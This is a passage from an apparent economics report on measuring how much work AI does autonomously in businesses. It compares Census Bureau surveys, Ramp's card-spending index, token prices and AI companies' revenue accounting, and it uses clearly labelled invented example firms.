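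Even so, the answers put a rough upper limit on the share of firms where AI does one kind of autonomous work, replacing employees' tasks. If 66% of AI-using firms used AI only to help employees, at most 34% had it replace any task, or about 6% of all firms. If 29% of those had it replace more than a small number of tasks, they make up under 2% of all firms. The calculation combines a two-week rate of AI use with answers covering six months. It also counts firms, so a few very large ones could still account for a lot of work.

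### Why workers and executives report more

Allen compares BTOS with two surveys that ask different respondents about AI use. Academic economists run the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks 5,000 to 6,000 people whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asked 1,032 business executives about AI in November 2025.

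| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Whoever at the firm fills in the form | Any AI, in any business function, in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI, for their own job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78%, weighted by employment |

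Allen thinks the largest source of the differences is probably which firms each survey reaches. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms and provide 56% of jobs, but they make up about 2% of BTOS responses and 27% of the executives' survey. In figures that Bonney and colleagues published a few weeks later, weighting BTOS by employment raises its estimate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between it and the executives' figure. Something else has to explain most of the remaining 46 points.

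Different definitions probably explain a good part of the gap. The executives saw a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, which reminds people of uses they might not recall from a yes-or-no question with four examples. Their figure for language models alone was 54%. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may also still take the question to mean substantial use.

A shorter time window lowers measured AI use only modestly. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, and 35.2% had used it in the previous week.

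Respondents also differ in what they know. Around 10% of BTOS respondents choose "do not know", and the bureau keeps them in the total. Excluding them would raise the 18% figure to about 20%. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of survey with nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and they argue that senior executives have the best view of their own firms. But executives may feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI, so Allen treats their figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

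The hardest AI use to measure is what employees do without telling anyone. Allen doubts that this "shadow AI" still explains much, because executives already report such high rates. That is a fair point about executives, but less so about the people who fill in BTOS. The employment-weighted share of firms where workers use AI can't be smaller than the share of workers who use it, because every worker who uses AI works at such a firm. It should be much larger, since very few firms have every employee using AI. Yet both figures are 41%. The two surveys cover somewhat different people (BTOS excludes government, for example), but firms are almost certainly missing much of their staff's AI use. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey, interviewed the person in charge of technology at each business and acknowledged that this approach can't detect shadow use.

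The gap between workers' and firms' reported AI use hasn't closed since. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reports Census Bureau data from August in which about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job. The bureau's rate for firms that month was about 23%.

Neither of the other surveys measures autonomy any better. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Hours are a better measure of intensity than a yes-or-no answer, but they count only a person's time, so an agent that works through the night adds almost nothing to the total.

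### Breadth and depth in the United Kingdom

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, has tried to measure how intensively businesses use AI as well as how many use it. According to UKTN (2026), the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026. As a proxy for intensity, the ONS counts how many AI technologies each business uses. Among adopters, the average rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, according to TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*.

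The average understates how much early adopters have expanded their use, because new adopters tend to start with fewer technologies and pull it down. If the newcomers use 1.4 technologies each, as the early adopters did in 2023, the early adopters must now use about 2.0 for the average to reach 1.6, which is still modest growth over nearly three years.

The bigger weakness is the proxy, a count of the technologies a firm uses. A firm that used a language model for the occasional letter in 2023 and now uses the same kind of model to handle its whole inbox would count as using one technology in both years. The count would also have missed the nearly fourfold growth in text among the early adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise.

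### Whether firms can see it coming

BTOS respondents also say whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Accurate forecasts would give a regulator several months' notice of a surge in use. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the forecasts with what firms reported six months later.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' predictions of AI use were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, with large differences between industries. Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes* finds that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. According to TechInformed (2026), firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the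 last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

A forecast that missed by 2 points was about as accurate as assuming no change, because the rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 2 every six months. The forecasts made in late 2025 were better, missing by about 1 point when assuming no change would have missed by about 3.

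Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded about 23%, but by October the actual rate was between 24% and 25%. Firms correctly expected use to rise but slightly underestimated how much. Highfill and Samuels also found that forecasts were too low in finance and professional services, two of the heaviest users. If forecasts fall short when adoption speeds up, they are least useful as an early warning when a regulator most needs one. The usable record is also shorter than the dates suggest, because some forecasts made before November 2025 were based on a different question from the one that measured actual use six months later.

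The survey's question about expected AI use is of some use for predicting adoption, and a regulator could reasonably look more closely at a sector where the gap between expected and current use is widening. But the question has almost no value as a warning about autonomy, because a bank that already uses AI to draft letters and plans to let agents approve refunds next spring will answer yes to the questions about current and expected use both now and in the spring.

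## Corporate card and token spending

The Census Bureau's survey relies on the respondent knowing whether anyone at the firm used AI in the past two weeks. Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp supplies businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, and since 2025 its economists have used its payment records to publish the Ramp AI Index, a monthly measure of business spending on AI.

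### How Ramp builds the index

Ramp's customers upload receipts and bills, and software extracts the text of each line. Ramp identifies AI purchases from the merchant's name and these line items, which can show whether a bill from Google, for example, is for advertising or an AI subscription. A firm counts as an adopter in any month when it made at least one AI payment. According to TechInformed (2026), the purchases include chat subscriptions, coding agents, API tokens and rented computing chips. Most of the money Ramp handles moves by invoice, so the index covers more than small card purchases.

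The sample in Ramp (2025) started with more than 30,000 businesses and had passed 70,000 by June 2026 and 85,000 by October.

In June 2026 Ramp shifted the index from adoption to spending per employee, arguing in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". This claim was premature, since only a little over half of Ramp's customers were paying for AI. That share rose by 12.1 points in the year to September, and at that pace it would take more than three years to reach 100%.

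Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), published in the spring, shows that the adoption rate had nearly doubled since the start of 2025, while average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold. An adoption rate therefore doesn't reflect almost all of the growth in spending.

Ramp calculates spending per employee by dividing each firm's monthly AI payments by its number of employees. It leaves out firms that pay nothing for AI, then publishes the median for all paying firms, the top 10% and the top 1%. If about 57% of 85,000 firms pay for AI, the top 1% is only about 480 firms.

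Small firms spend more on AI per employee, although they are less likely to pay for it at all. In Ramp's summer figures, median spending per employee was $23 at firms with fewer than 25 employees and $3 at firms with 100 or more. A two-person design studio with one $20 subscription spends $10 per employee, while a factory with 1,000 workers and 150 such subscriptions spends $3.

The measure also rises when firms cut staff. If an insurance agency lays off 15 of its 25 people and its AI bill stays the same, its spending per employee goes up 2.5-fold. If agents have taken over the work of those 15 people, the measure correctly rises as AI does more autonomous work, while the employment-weighted adoption rate would fall. But spending per employee would rise just as much if the agency had laid them off because it lost customers.

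### What firms spent in October 2026

Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported in November that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October 2026. Among those customers, the typical firm spent $16.32 per employee, the median firm in the top 10% spent $801, and the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200, 625 times as much as the typical firm.

Kharazian also estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If 10,000 firms paid $10 million in total, 100 of them would pay an average of $80,000 each and the other 9,900 about $200 each. A few hundred heavy users could therefore double their use of AI without changing the figure for the typical firm.

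Ramp uses "the top 1%" for both the firms that bring in 80% of the revenue and the firms that spend the most per employee, but these aren't necessarily the same firms. In a month, a startup that spends $10,000 on each of its five employees pays $50,000, while a bank that spends $50 on each of its 50,000 employees pays $2.5 million. Only the startup would be in the top 1% by spending per employee, but the bank would bring OpenAI 50 times as much revenue.

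Some of the largest buyers resell what they buy. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, the coding products Cursor and GitHub Copilot account for close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Developers at many thousands of firms use those products, so AI use is less concentrated than payments to AI companies.

The November release was the first to divide spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Much of this spending probably pays for work like that at Northgate Software, the invented firm where engineers run coding agents all day and approve each step, but payment records don't show whether it does.

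The most interesting figure for autonomy is customer service's share of classified spending, which rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suggests that companies may be deploying customer service chatbots, which often answer customers without an employee approving each reply. If so, the rise would reflect a shift toward autonomous work. But the same spending could pay for software that drafts replies for staff to send. Ramp has also only just started classifying spending by department, so a few large customers or a change in labeling could have produced a jump this big.

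### Why Ramp's rate is so much higher than the Census Bureau's

Ramp's AI adoption rate was 50.4% in March 2026, about 2.7 times the Census Bureau's 18.9%. By October the ratio had fallen to about 2.3 because the Census rate had risen to between 24% and 25%. Some comparisons make the gap look wider by using figures from different dates. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September rate with a Census rate from early May, although it labels the Census figure as dated.

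The obvious explanation is that Ramp's customers aren't typical US businesses. Ramp says that they are larger than most US firms, grow faster and are more open to new technology, although software startups make up less than 10% of them. Firm size and industry account for only part of the gap, because Ramp's rate is much higher even among similar firms:

| Group | Ramp: share paying for AI | Census Bureau: share using AI |
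|---|---|---|
| Small firms, fall 2026 | 50.0% (1–24 employees) | 21–23% (1–19 employees) |
| Finance, spring 2026 | 68% | 33.9% |
| Retail, spring 2026 | 44% | about 14% |

The great majority of US firms have fewer than 25 employees, so reweighting Ramp's sample to the national mix of sizes would lower its September rate from 55.9% to a little over 50%. That would close only about five points of the roughly 31-point gap between the two measures.

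Bank data show that Ramp's small customers differ from other small firms. Chase (2026) found that about 16% of its small business customers paid for AI in July, compared with about half of Ramp's. Both figures come from payment records, so that method can't explain Ramp's higher rate. Chase would miss firms that pay with another bank's card and may count different AI vendors, but these differences are unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

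Young, fast-growing firms probably explain much of it. JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* reports that 10% of businesses founded in 2025 were paying for AI within six months, a level that businesses founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach. Venture-backed firms also spend far more on AI than others, with a median of $76 per employee a month in Ramp's summer figures, against $7 at firms owned by private equity. According to TechInformed, Ramp's research on AI and jobs found that adopters were larger, faster growing and more likely to have venture backing before they started paying for AI.

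The two measures also differ in that Ramp counts firms that pay for AI, while the Census Bureau asks whether firms have used it in the past two weeks. Harbor Dental, the invented practice with four chat subscriptions, counts as an adopter in Ramp's data every month. If the one receptionist who uses them is on vacation, the practice can truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it hasn't used AI in the past two weeks. A firm that uses only free tools should say yes to the Census Bureau, but Ramp wouldn't count it. Chase found that most business owners reported using AI, even though few of its customers paid for it.

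Ramp has repeatedly answered criticism of its sample by arguing that true adoption is probably even higher, because its data miss free tools and personal accounts. This is right about Ramp's customers, but it doesn't follow for US businesses in general. Ramp's customers are unusual in ways that push the estimate up, and there is no reason to think the two errors are the same size. Ramp was right that the old Census question missed a lot of AI use, as the jump after the rewording showed, but its own rate is too high to use as a national estimate.

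Even so, Ramp's charts describe the rate as the share of "U.S. businesses", and others repeat this. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added 14 of Ramp's series to FRED, its widely used public database of economic statistics. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the post that introduced them, cites the index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. It refers readers to the notes under the graphs for how representative the data are.

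### Purchases that don't appear in the records

Ramp can't observe free accounts or subscriptions that employees buy for themselves and use at work. Most of this use is probably ordinary chat, with a person asking each question, so leaving it out has little effect on an estimate of autonomous work.

Other gaps matter more for measuring autonomy. Companies can buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their existing contracts with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The cloud provider bills for the models together with storage and databases, and Ramp can recognize the AI portion only if a line item names it. Large firms often have a reason to buy this way because they have spending commitments with a cloud provider. Pell Freight, the invented company whose agents process invoices overnight, could easily do the same, and its spending on agents might then not appear in the index.

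Companies also pay for AI inside other software. A retailer might buy a customer service system that includes an agent, and the payment would look like any other software purchase. TechInformed reports that Ramp studies this "embedded" AI where vendors charge for it separately, and that products billed by usage now account for 36% of that spending, up from 24% a year earlier. When a vendor includes AI in the standard price, there is no separate charge to count.

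AI companies don't buy their own models, so this use doesn't appear in card payments. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. If agents do large amounts of work without human direction anywhere, AI companies are among the most likely places, and no sample of customers would include that work.

### From spending to tokens

A change in spending is a poor guide to token use unless the effective price is also known. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the effective price at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026, its peak for the year, and at $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41%. A firm whose token bill stayed the same over those months would have been buying 69% more tokens by September (1.15 / 0.68 ≈ 1.69).

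Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that Kharazian attributes the fall to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. OpenAI, for example, had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, and some businesses had started making cheaper models the default for their staff.

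Greater use of agents can also lower the effective price. Most of the tokens agents use are cheap cached text, so a firm that moves from chat to agents will usually buy many more tokens at a lower average price. A falling price may therefore be partly the result of a rapid increase in agent use.

For October, the 1.65% rise in spending and the 21% fall in price give the growth in tokens directly, if both figures cover the same purchases:

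tokens = spending ÷ effective price = 1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29

That is growth of about 29% in a month when spending barely changed.

However, the two figures almost certainly don't cover the same purchases. The spending figure comes from card and bill payments, which include flat-rate subscriptions. Ramp takes prices and token counts from firms that use its Token Spend Management product, which imports usage and billing records from AI providers. Ramp says this sample isn't representative of all AI spending on its platform, though the results point in the same direction. An earlier note in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* says the sample leans slightly more toward technology firms.

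Ramp's dashboard lets readers check the calculation using only the firms whose tokens Ramp can count. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, these firms' spending on tokens rose 8.9% and the number of tokens they used rose 37.1%. The price per token therefore fell about 21%, which is probably the source of the matching figure in the November release. So these firms' use grew by 37%, and the 29% figure comes from combining their prices with everyone's spending.

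Token growth among Ramp's other customers depends mostly on how much their prices changed. If their effective price fell by only 10%, they would have bought about 13% more tokens for 1.65% more money. Under any reasonable assumption, tokens grew much faster than spending, but the estimate for the whole customer base could be anywhere from the low teens to the high thirties.

The effective prices in Ramp's data are also volatile. In early September, Roytburg reported 48 cents for OpenAI's models and 90 cents for Anthropic's. Ramp's dashboard gives 80 and 73 cents for the week ending September 25, and 46 and 61 cents four weeks later. OpenAI didn't raise and then cut its list prices by that much, so customers probably moved to a more expensive model and back, or Ramp changed the calculation. An estimate of monthly token growth therefore depends heavily on the weeks chosen.

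Even an accurate token count would leave it uncertain how much work AI did, because tokens differ in what they can do. Stewart cites Epoch AI research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A cheap model in late 2026 may finish a task that needed an expensive one in the spring. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) expects image and video generation to push spending up because it costs much more than text. A marketing team that starts making video ads could double its AI bill without giving AI much more work.

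### Revisions, new methods and holidays

Ramp publishes its figures within weeks, far sooner than most official statistics on business spending, but it often revises them. The figure for the top 1% of firms changes most, because it rests on so few firms:

| Month in 2026 | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,401 | $7,976 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,360 |

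Ramp raised the July figure after more July transactions reached its records. Ramp hasn't published the later September figure, but it can be calculated from Ramp's statement in the November release that October's $10,200 was 9% higher.

In September, Ramp reported that spending per employee in the top 1% had fallen 9.7%, and Roytburg cited this as one of several signs that demand for AI was weakening. Ramp's later figure for August is 19% higher than its first one and 7% higher than the revised July figure. Spending therefore seems to have risen, unless Ramp has since raised the July figure by at least another 7%. Ramp had warned that the estimate was volatile and could change.

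Changes in method also move the series. When Ramp redesigned the index in June, it changed how it tracks purchases from AI vendors. Under the old method, 34.4% of firms paid Anthropic in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The June release implies 38.5% for the same month, a difference of four points, which is about as much as overall adoption gained between March and July. The sample also grew by about a fifth between June and October. The new firms may use more or less AI than existing customers, so part of any month's change could reflect who joined Ramp.

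Spending also varies with the calendar. Ramp has observed declines around November and December, and suggested that engineers' vacations might also explain the August fall. The August fall has probably vanished, so it is weak evidence for a summer pattern. A regular dip at the end of the year would be more informative, because agents that work without supervision can keep running when employees go on vacation. Such a dip would fit the weekly pattern Stevens found in token use.

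### Tokens used to meet targets

In early 2026, some technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of good work, and some employees responded by using as many tokens as they could, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta based performance reviews partly on how much AI employees used, and that some heavy users across the industry ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month.

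Amazon is the clearest case of waste. Its employees gave AI throwaway tasks to climb an internal leaderboard that ranked them by token use, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Amazon shut the leaderboard down, and an executive told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Meta closed its own leaderboard in May.

Uber is a more ambiguous example. Its engineers spent the company's annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months, and the company then capped employees' use. A senior executive said there was no clear link between token use and more useful features for customers. The engineers may have wasted tokens to look productive, but they may also have done real work whose value was hard to see, or the budget may have been too small.

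People can also waste tokens without trying to use more of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes how Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a coding agent in one weekend. His account refilled automatically whenever it ran out, and he blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and on conversations that drifted away from what was needed.

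A pointless task can be fully autonomous, because an employee can start an agent on it and never look at the result. Counting its tokens as autonomous work would overstate how much useful work AI does alone, although a regulator worried about unsupervised agents might still want to count them. Nobody has estimated how many tokens went to such tasks. The known cases mostly involve large technology companies, which may not be in Ramp's sample.

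Efforts to cut waste distort the data in the opposite direction. Jenkins now uses tools that force the AI to reply in short, blunt sentences, and estimates that one of them cuts token use by 70%. If every firm did this, token counts would fall sharply while the amount of work stayed the same. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. Bills would then be a much better guide to how much work AI does, although they still wouldn't show who supervised it.

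Sellers have encouraged heavy spending. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, or about $20,800 a month. Roytburg found that the top 1% of firms in Ramp's August data spent roughly a third as much. But Huang was talking about engineers, and Ramp's figure is an average over all employees. If engineers are half the staff of a firm that spends $10,200 a month per employee, and they account for 72% of its AI spending, the firm spends about $14,700 a month on each engineer, or 70% of Huang's target.

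### Ramp's interest in the results

Ramp sells tools for controlling AI spending, so it benefits when finance chiefs worry about their AI bills. In its spring 2026 report, it called AI the "most under-managed" category of business spending. On July 16, 2026, it launched Token Spend Management, which it had developed with usage data from more than 1,300 businesses and 110 trillion tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026). Ramp said in the launch announcement that customers' spending on tokens had grown 20.7-fold since June 2025.

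There is little sign that this has slanted the numbers. Kharazian spent much of the fall arguing that growth in AI spending was faltering and prices were falling, claims that give finance chiefs less reason to buy cost controls. Ramp also lets anyone download the index, broken down by firm size and industry. But outsiders can't examine the underlying transactions, so they can't check how Ramp identified AI purchases or why its August figure rose by 19%.

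Token Spend Management may also bias the price data, because firms that sign up for it are probably more worried about their AI bills than other firms and so quicker to move their staff to cheaper models. If so, the effective price has fallen less for Ramp's other customers, and the 29% estimate of token growth in October is too high for Ramp's customers as a whole.

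## Revenue of the companies that sell AI models

The revenue of the companies that sell AI models covers everyone who pays them, including individual subscribers and large firms that buy through a cloud company, whereas Ramp's records cover only payments by its own customers. These revenue figures became much easier to check in October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public.

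### The latest figures

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). These figures follow GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, and come from the company's SEC filing.

OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, relies on an unnamed person for the company's third-quarter revenue, which was nearly three times the figure a year earlier.

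| Company | Measure | Period or date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GAAP revenue | July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | SEC filing |
| Anthropic | Run-rate revenue | October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | SEC filing, from internal data |
| OpenAI | Quarterly revenue | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Annualized revenue | End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report |
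| Microsoft | Paid seats for 365 Copilot, its office assistant | 2026 | more than 20 million | Company statement |

Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of much larger businesses. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in its latest reported quarter, but that revenue includes ordinary storage and the computing that Google sells to Anthropic. Microsoft's count of paid AI seats is more specific to AI. At $30 a month each, 20 million seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year, but large customers negotiate discounts, and a paid seat may go unused.

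### Run-rate revenue

Fast-growing companies often quote run-rate revenue, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Reuters Breakingviews described the same formula in May (quoted in Willison, 2026), so Anthropic's figures since then are probably comparable with each other.

Under this formula, each extra dollar of usage fees in the 28 days adds $13 to the run-rate. Suppose a model company normally earns $100 million in usage fees every 28 days, for a run-rate of $1.3 billion. If one customer pays an extra $30 million for a one-off project to rewrite its old software, the run-rate jumps to $1.69 billion, although the company will earn only about $1.33 billion that year.

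Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. If usage fees account for the whole increase, revenue was only about $770 million higher in the 28 days to October 31 than in the 28 days to September 30. Anthropic warns in its filing that the run-rate can fluctuate with holiday usage and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has verified the internal data behind the figure.

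Anthropic's run-rate is consistent with its reported revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts the run-rate at just over $65 billion at the end of July. If August's run-rate was between July's and September's, the average for the quarter was about $68 billion, which implies quarterly revenue of about $17 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported.

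A run-rate can describe one month accurately and still be a poor forecast of later revenue. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026), but the company earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Reported figures for OpenAI's run-rate have been less reliable. On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the quarter. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion, and AI stocks fell (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). If a rule covered AI companies with more than $60 billion in annualized revenue and relied on these reports, it would have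 applied to OpenAI for nine days.

The quarterly figure supports the correction. If the run-rate had climbed steadily from $41 billion to $70 billion, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter would have been about $14 billion. A steady climb from $29 billion to $50 billion, also a 70% rise, would have brought in about $10 billion.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Token use could have increased a lot while revenue held steady, because Ramp's effective price for OpenAI's models fell by more than 40% in four weeks during that period.

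### Sales through a cloud company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. When a cloud company keeps part of the price, the model company can report the sale gross or net. Gross revenue includes everything the customer paid, and the cloud company's share is recorded as a cost. Net revenue includes only what the model company keeps.

Suppose two invented model companies, Alder and Birch, each sell $100 of tokens through a cloud company that keeps 20%. Alder reports gross revenue of $100, while Birch reports net revenue of $80. Each receives $80 in cash for the same number of tokens, but an analyst who divided reported revenue by the price per token would conclude that Alder's models had processed 25% more tokens.

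Adding up the revenue of several companies can also count the same money twice. The total depends on how the cloud company books its side of the $100 sale:

| Arrangement | Model company books | Cloud company books | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company reports gross, cloud company books its share | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| Model company reports net, cloud company books its share | $80 | $20 | $100 |
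| Cloud company buys for $80 and resells for $100 | $80 | $100 | $180 |

Adding the revenue of AI model companies to that of companies that build products on their models counts some spending twice. If a developer pays $100 for a coding product and its maker passes $60 on to Anthropic, the two companies' combined revenue is $160, though the developer paid only $100.

According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic reports sales through cloud marketplaces gross, before subtracting the cloud company's share. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have historically calculated revenue differently, so comparing Anthropic's $17 billion with OpenAI's $10 billion probably overstates Anthropic's lead. But gross reporting can't explain all of that lead, because even if every Anthropic sale had gone through a cloud company that kept 20%, Anthropic's net revenue for the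 quarter would have been $13.6 billion.

Accounting also explains part of the $20 billion cut to OpenAI's run-rate, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). If resellers keep 20%, switching from gross to net revenue could have cut the $70 billion figure by at most $14 billion, to $56 billion. A larger reseller share or something else must explain the rest. For example, if a cloud company sells a model as its own service and pays only a royalty, the cloud company records most of the revenue and the model company records very little.

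### Who pays, and for what

OpenAI's business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue in the spring, according to VentureBeat (2026), and more than half in the third quarter, according to Blake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in that quarter. Mills reported that OpenAI also added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

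The split between business and consumer revenue isn't the split between API fees and subscriptions. Companies buy ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, by subscription.

One company's revenue can also grow because it takes customers from another. OpenAI's finance chief said enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, and Roytburg noted that the growth seemed to come from a larger market share. When a firm switches from Claude to OpenAI's Codex, OpenAI's revenue rises even if AI does no more work than before. Analysts therefore need total revenue across sellers, but adding up each seller's revenue risks counting some of it twice.

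Anthropic's filing divides customers by size. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, reports that customers who paid at least $100,000 in the year to September brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%. They paid roughly $230 each on average, close to the $240 cost of a year's subscription at $20 a month, so most were probably individual subscribers. Some must be small firms that use the API, and many will have joined partway through the year.

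Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. By the usual definition, this means customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth probably came from existing customers spending more.

The closest thing to a revenue figure for agents comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, in which an analyst says that Claude Code's revenue run-rate had passed $2.5 billion in February. Both individuals and firms pay for Claude Code. The figure doesn't separate autonomous work from supervised work, so it would include what Northgate Software pays for supervised coding as well as what another firm pays to let Claude Code run unattended.

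Converting revenue into hours of work gives implausible results. Anthropic's effective price on Ramp was about 90 cents per million tokens over the summer. At that price, $16.956 billion buys about 19 quadrillion tokens. At one million tokens per hour of human work, the more cautious end of Epoch AI's range, that is the work of about 39 million full-time employees for three months. If cached text makes up 90% of the tokens, leaving it out cuts the estimate tenfold, to about 4 million employees. Both estimates still include chat and supervised coding.

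### What revenue leaves out

Like card records, revenue leaves out free use and the AI companies' own use of their models. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, and most of them presumably paid nothing.

Revenue also misses organizations that run models on their own hardware. A firm can download an open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone copy it) and run thousands of agents on it, and its payments go to chipmakers and the electric company. A firm can also build its own model, as Walmart has. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg, but payment records could easily miss a firm that runs them privately.

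Discounts can reduce revenue to almost nothing. In August 2025, the US government agreed to license ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for $1 each per agency, and Google's Gemini for $0.47 (Costa, 2026, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*). An agency with 50,000 employees would add less to OpenAI's revenue than one student with a paid subscription. Free credits for startups have the same effect, and startups are among the firms most likely to build products around agents.

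Sometimes a seller's computing capacity limits its revenue. In May, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was turning away business because it couldn't serve all the demand, and that every plan had usage limits. A jump in revenue after a new data center opens may therefore come from demand that already existed.

### Revenue without autonomous work

Revenue includes chat subscriptions in full, even when nobody uses them. Three of Harbor Dental's four represent no work at all.

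Prepaid commitments can also produce revenue from tokens that customers never use. Suppose Pell Freight agrees to spend $1 million in a year to get a discount, but its invoice agents use only $700,000 of tokens. If the contract lets the seller keep the difference, the seller will eventually record all $1 million as revenue.

Sellers sometimes invest in their own customers. If a model company puts $10 million into a startup that spends $6 million of it on the company's tokens, the $6 million counts as revenue. The startup's agents may do real work with those tokens, but it might have bought fewer with money from other investors. Anthropic is the customer in a much larger arrangement of this kind. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in it, and it has committed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO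 filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Ehsan points out that it's hard to tell how much the cloud companies would have grown without their investments.

### Market surveys by investors

Before Anthropic published its accounts, people relied mostly on surveys to compare the two companies' business customers. Costa compares four data series. The Ramp figures here are those VentureBeat reported for April.

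| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Share of companies' spending on language models | 27% | 40% | Invests in Anthropic |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | Share of large companies using the models in production | 78% | 44% | Invests in OpenAI |
| Ramp, April 2026 | Share of Ramp's customers paying | 32.3% | 34.4% | Sells tools to control AI spending |
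| Panel of about 1,000 companies | Share using the models | about 85% | about 55% | Independent, according to Costa |

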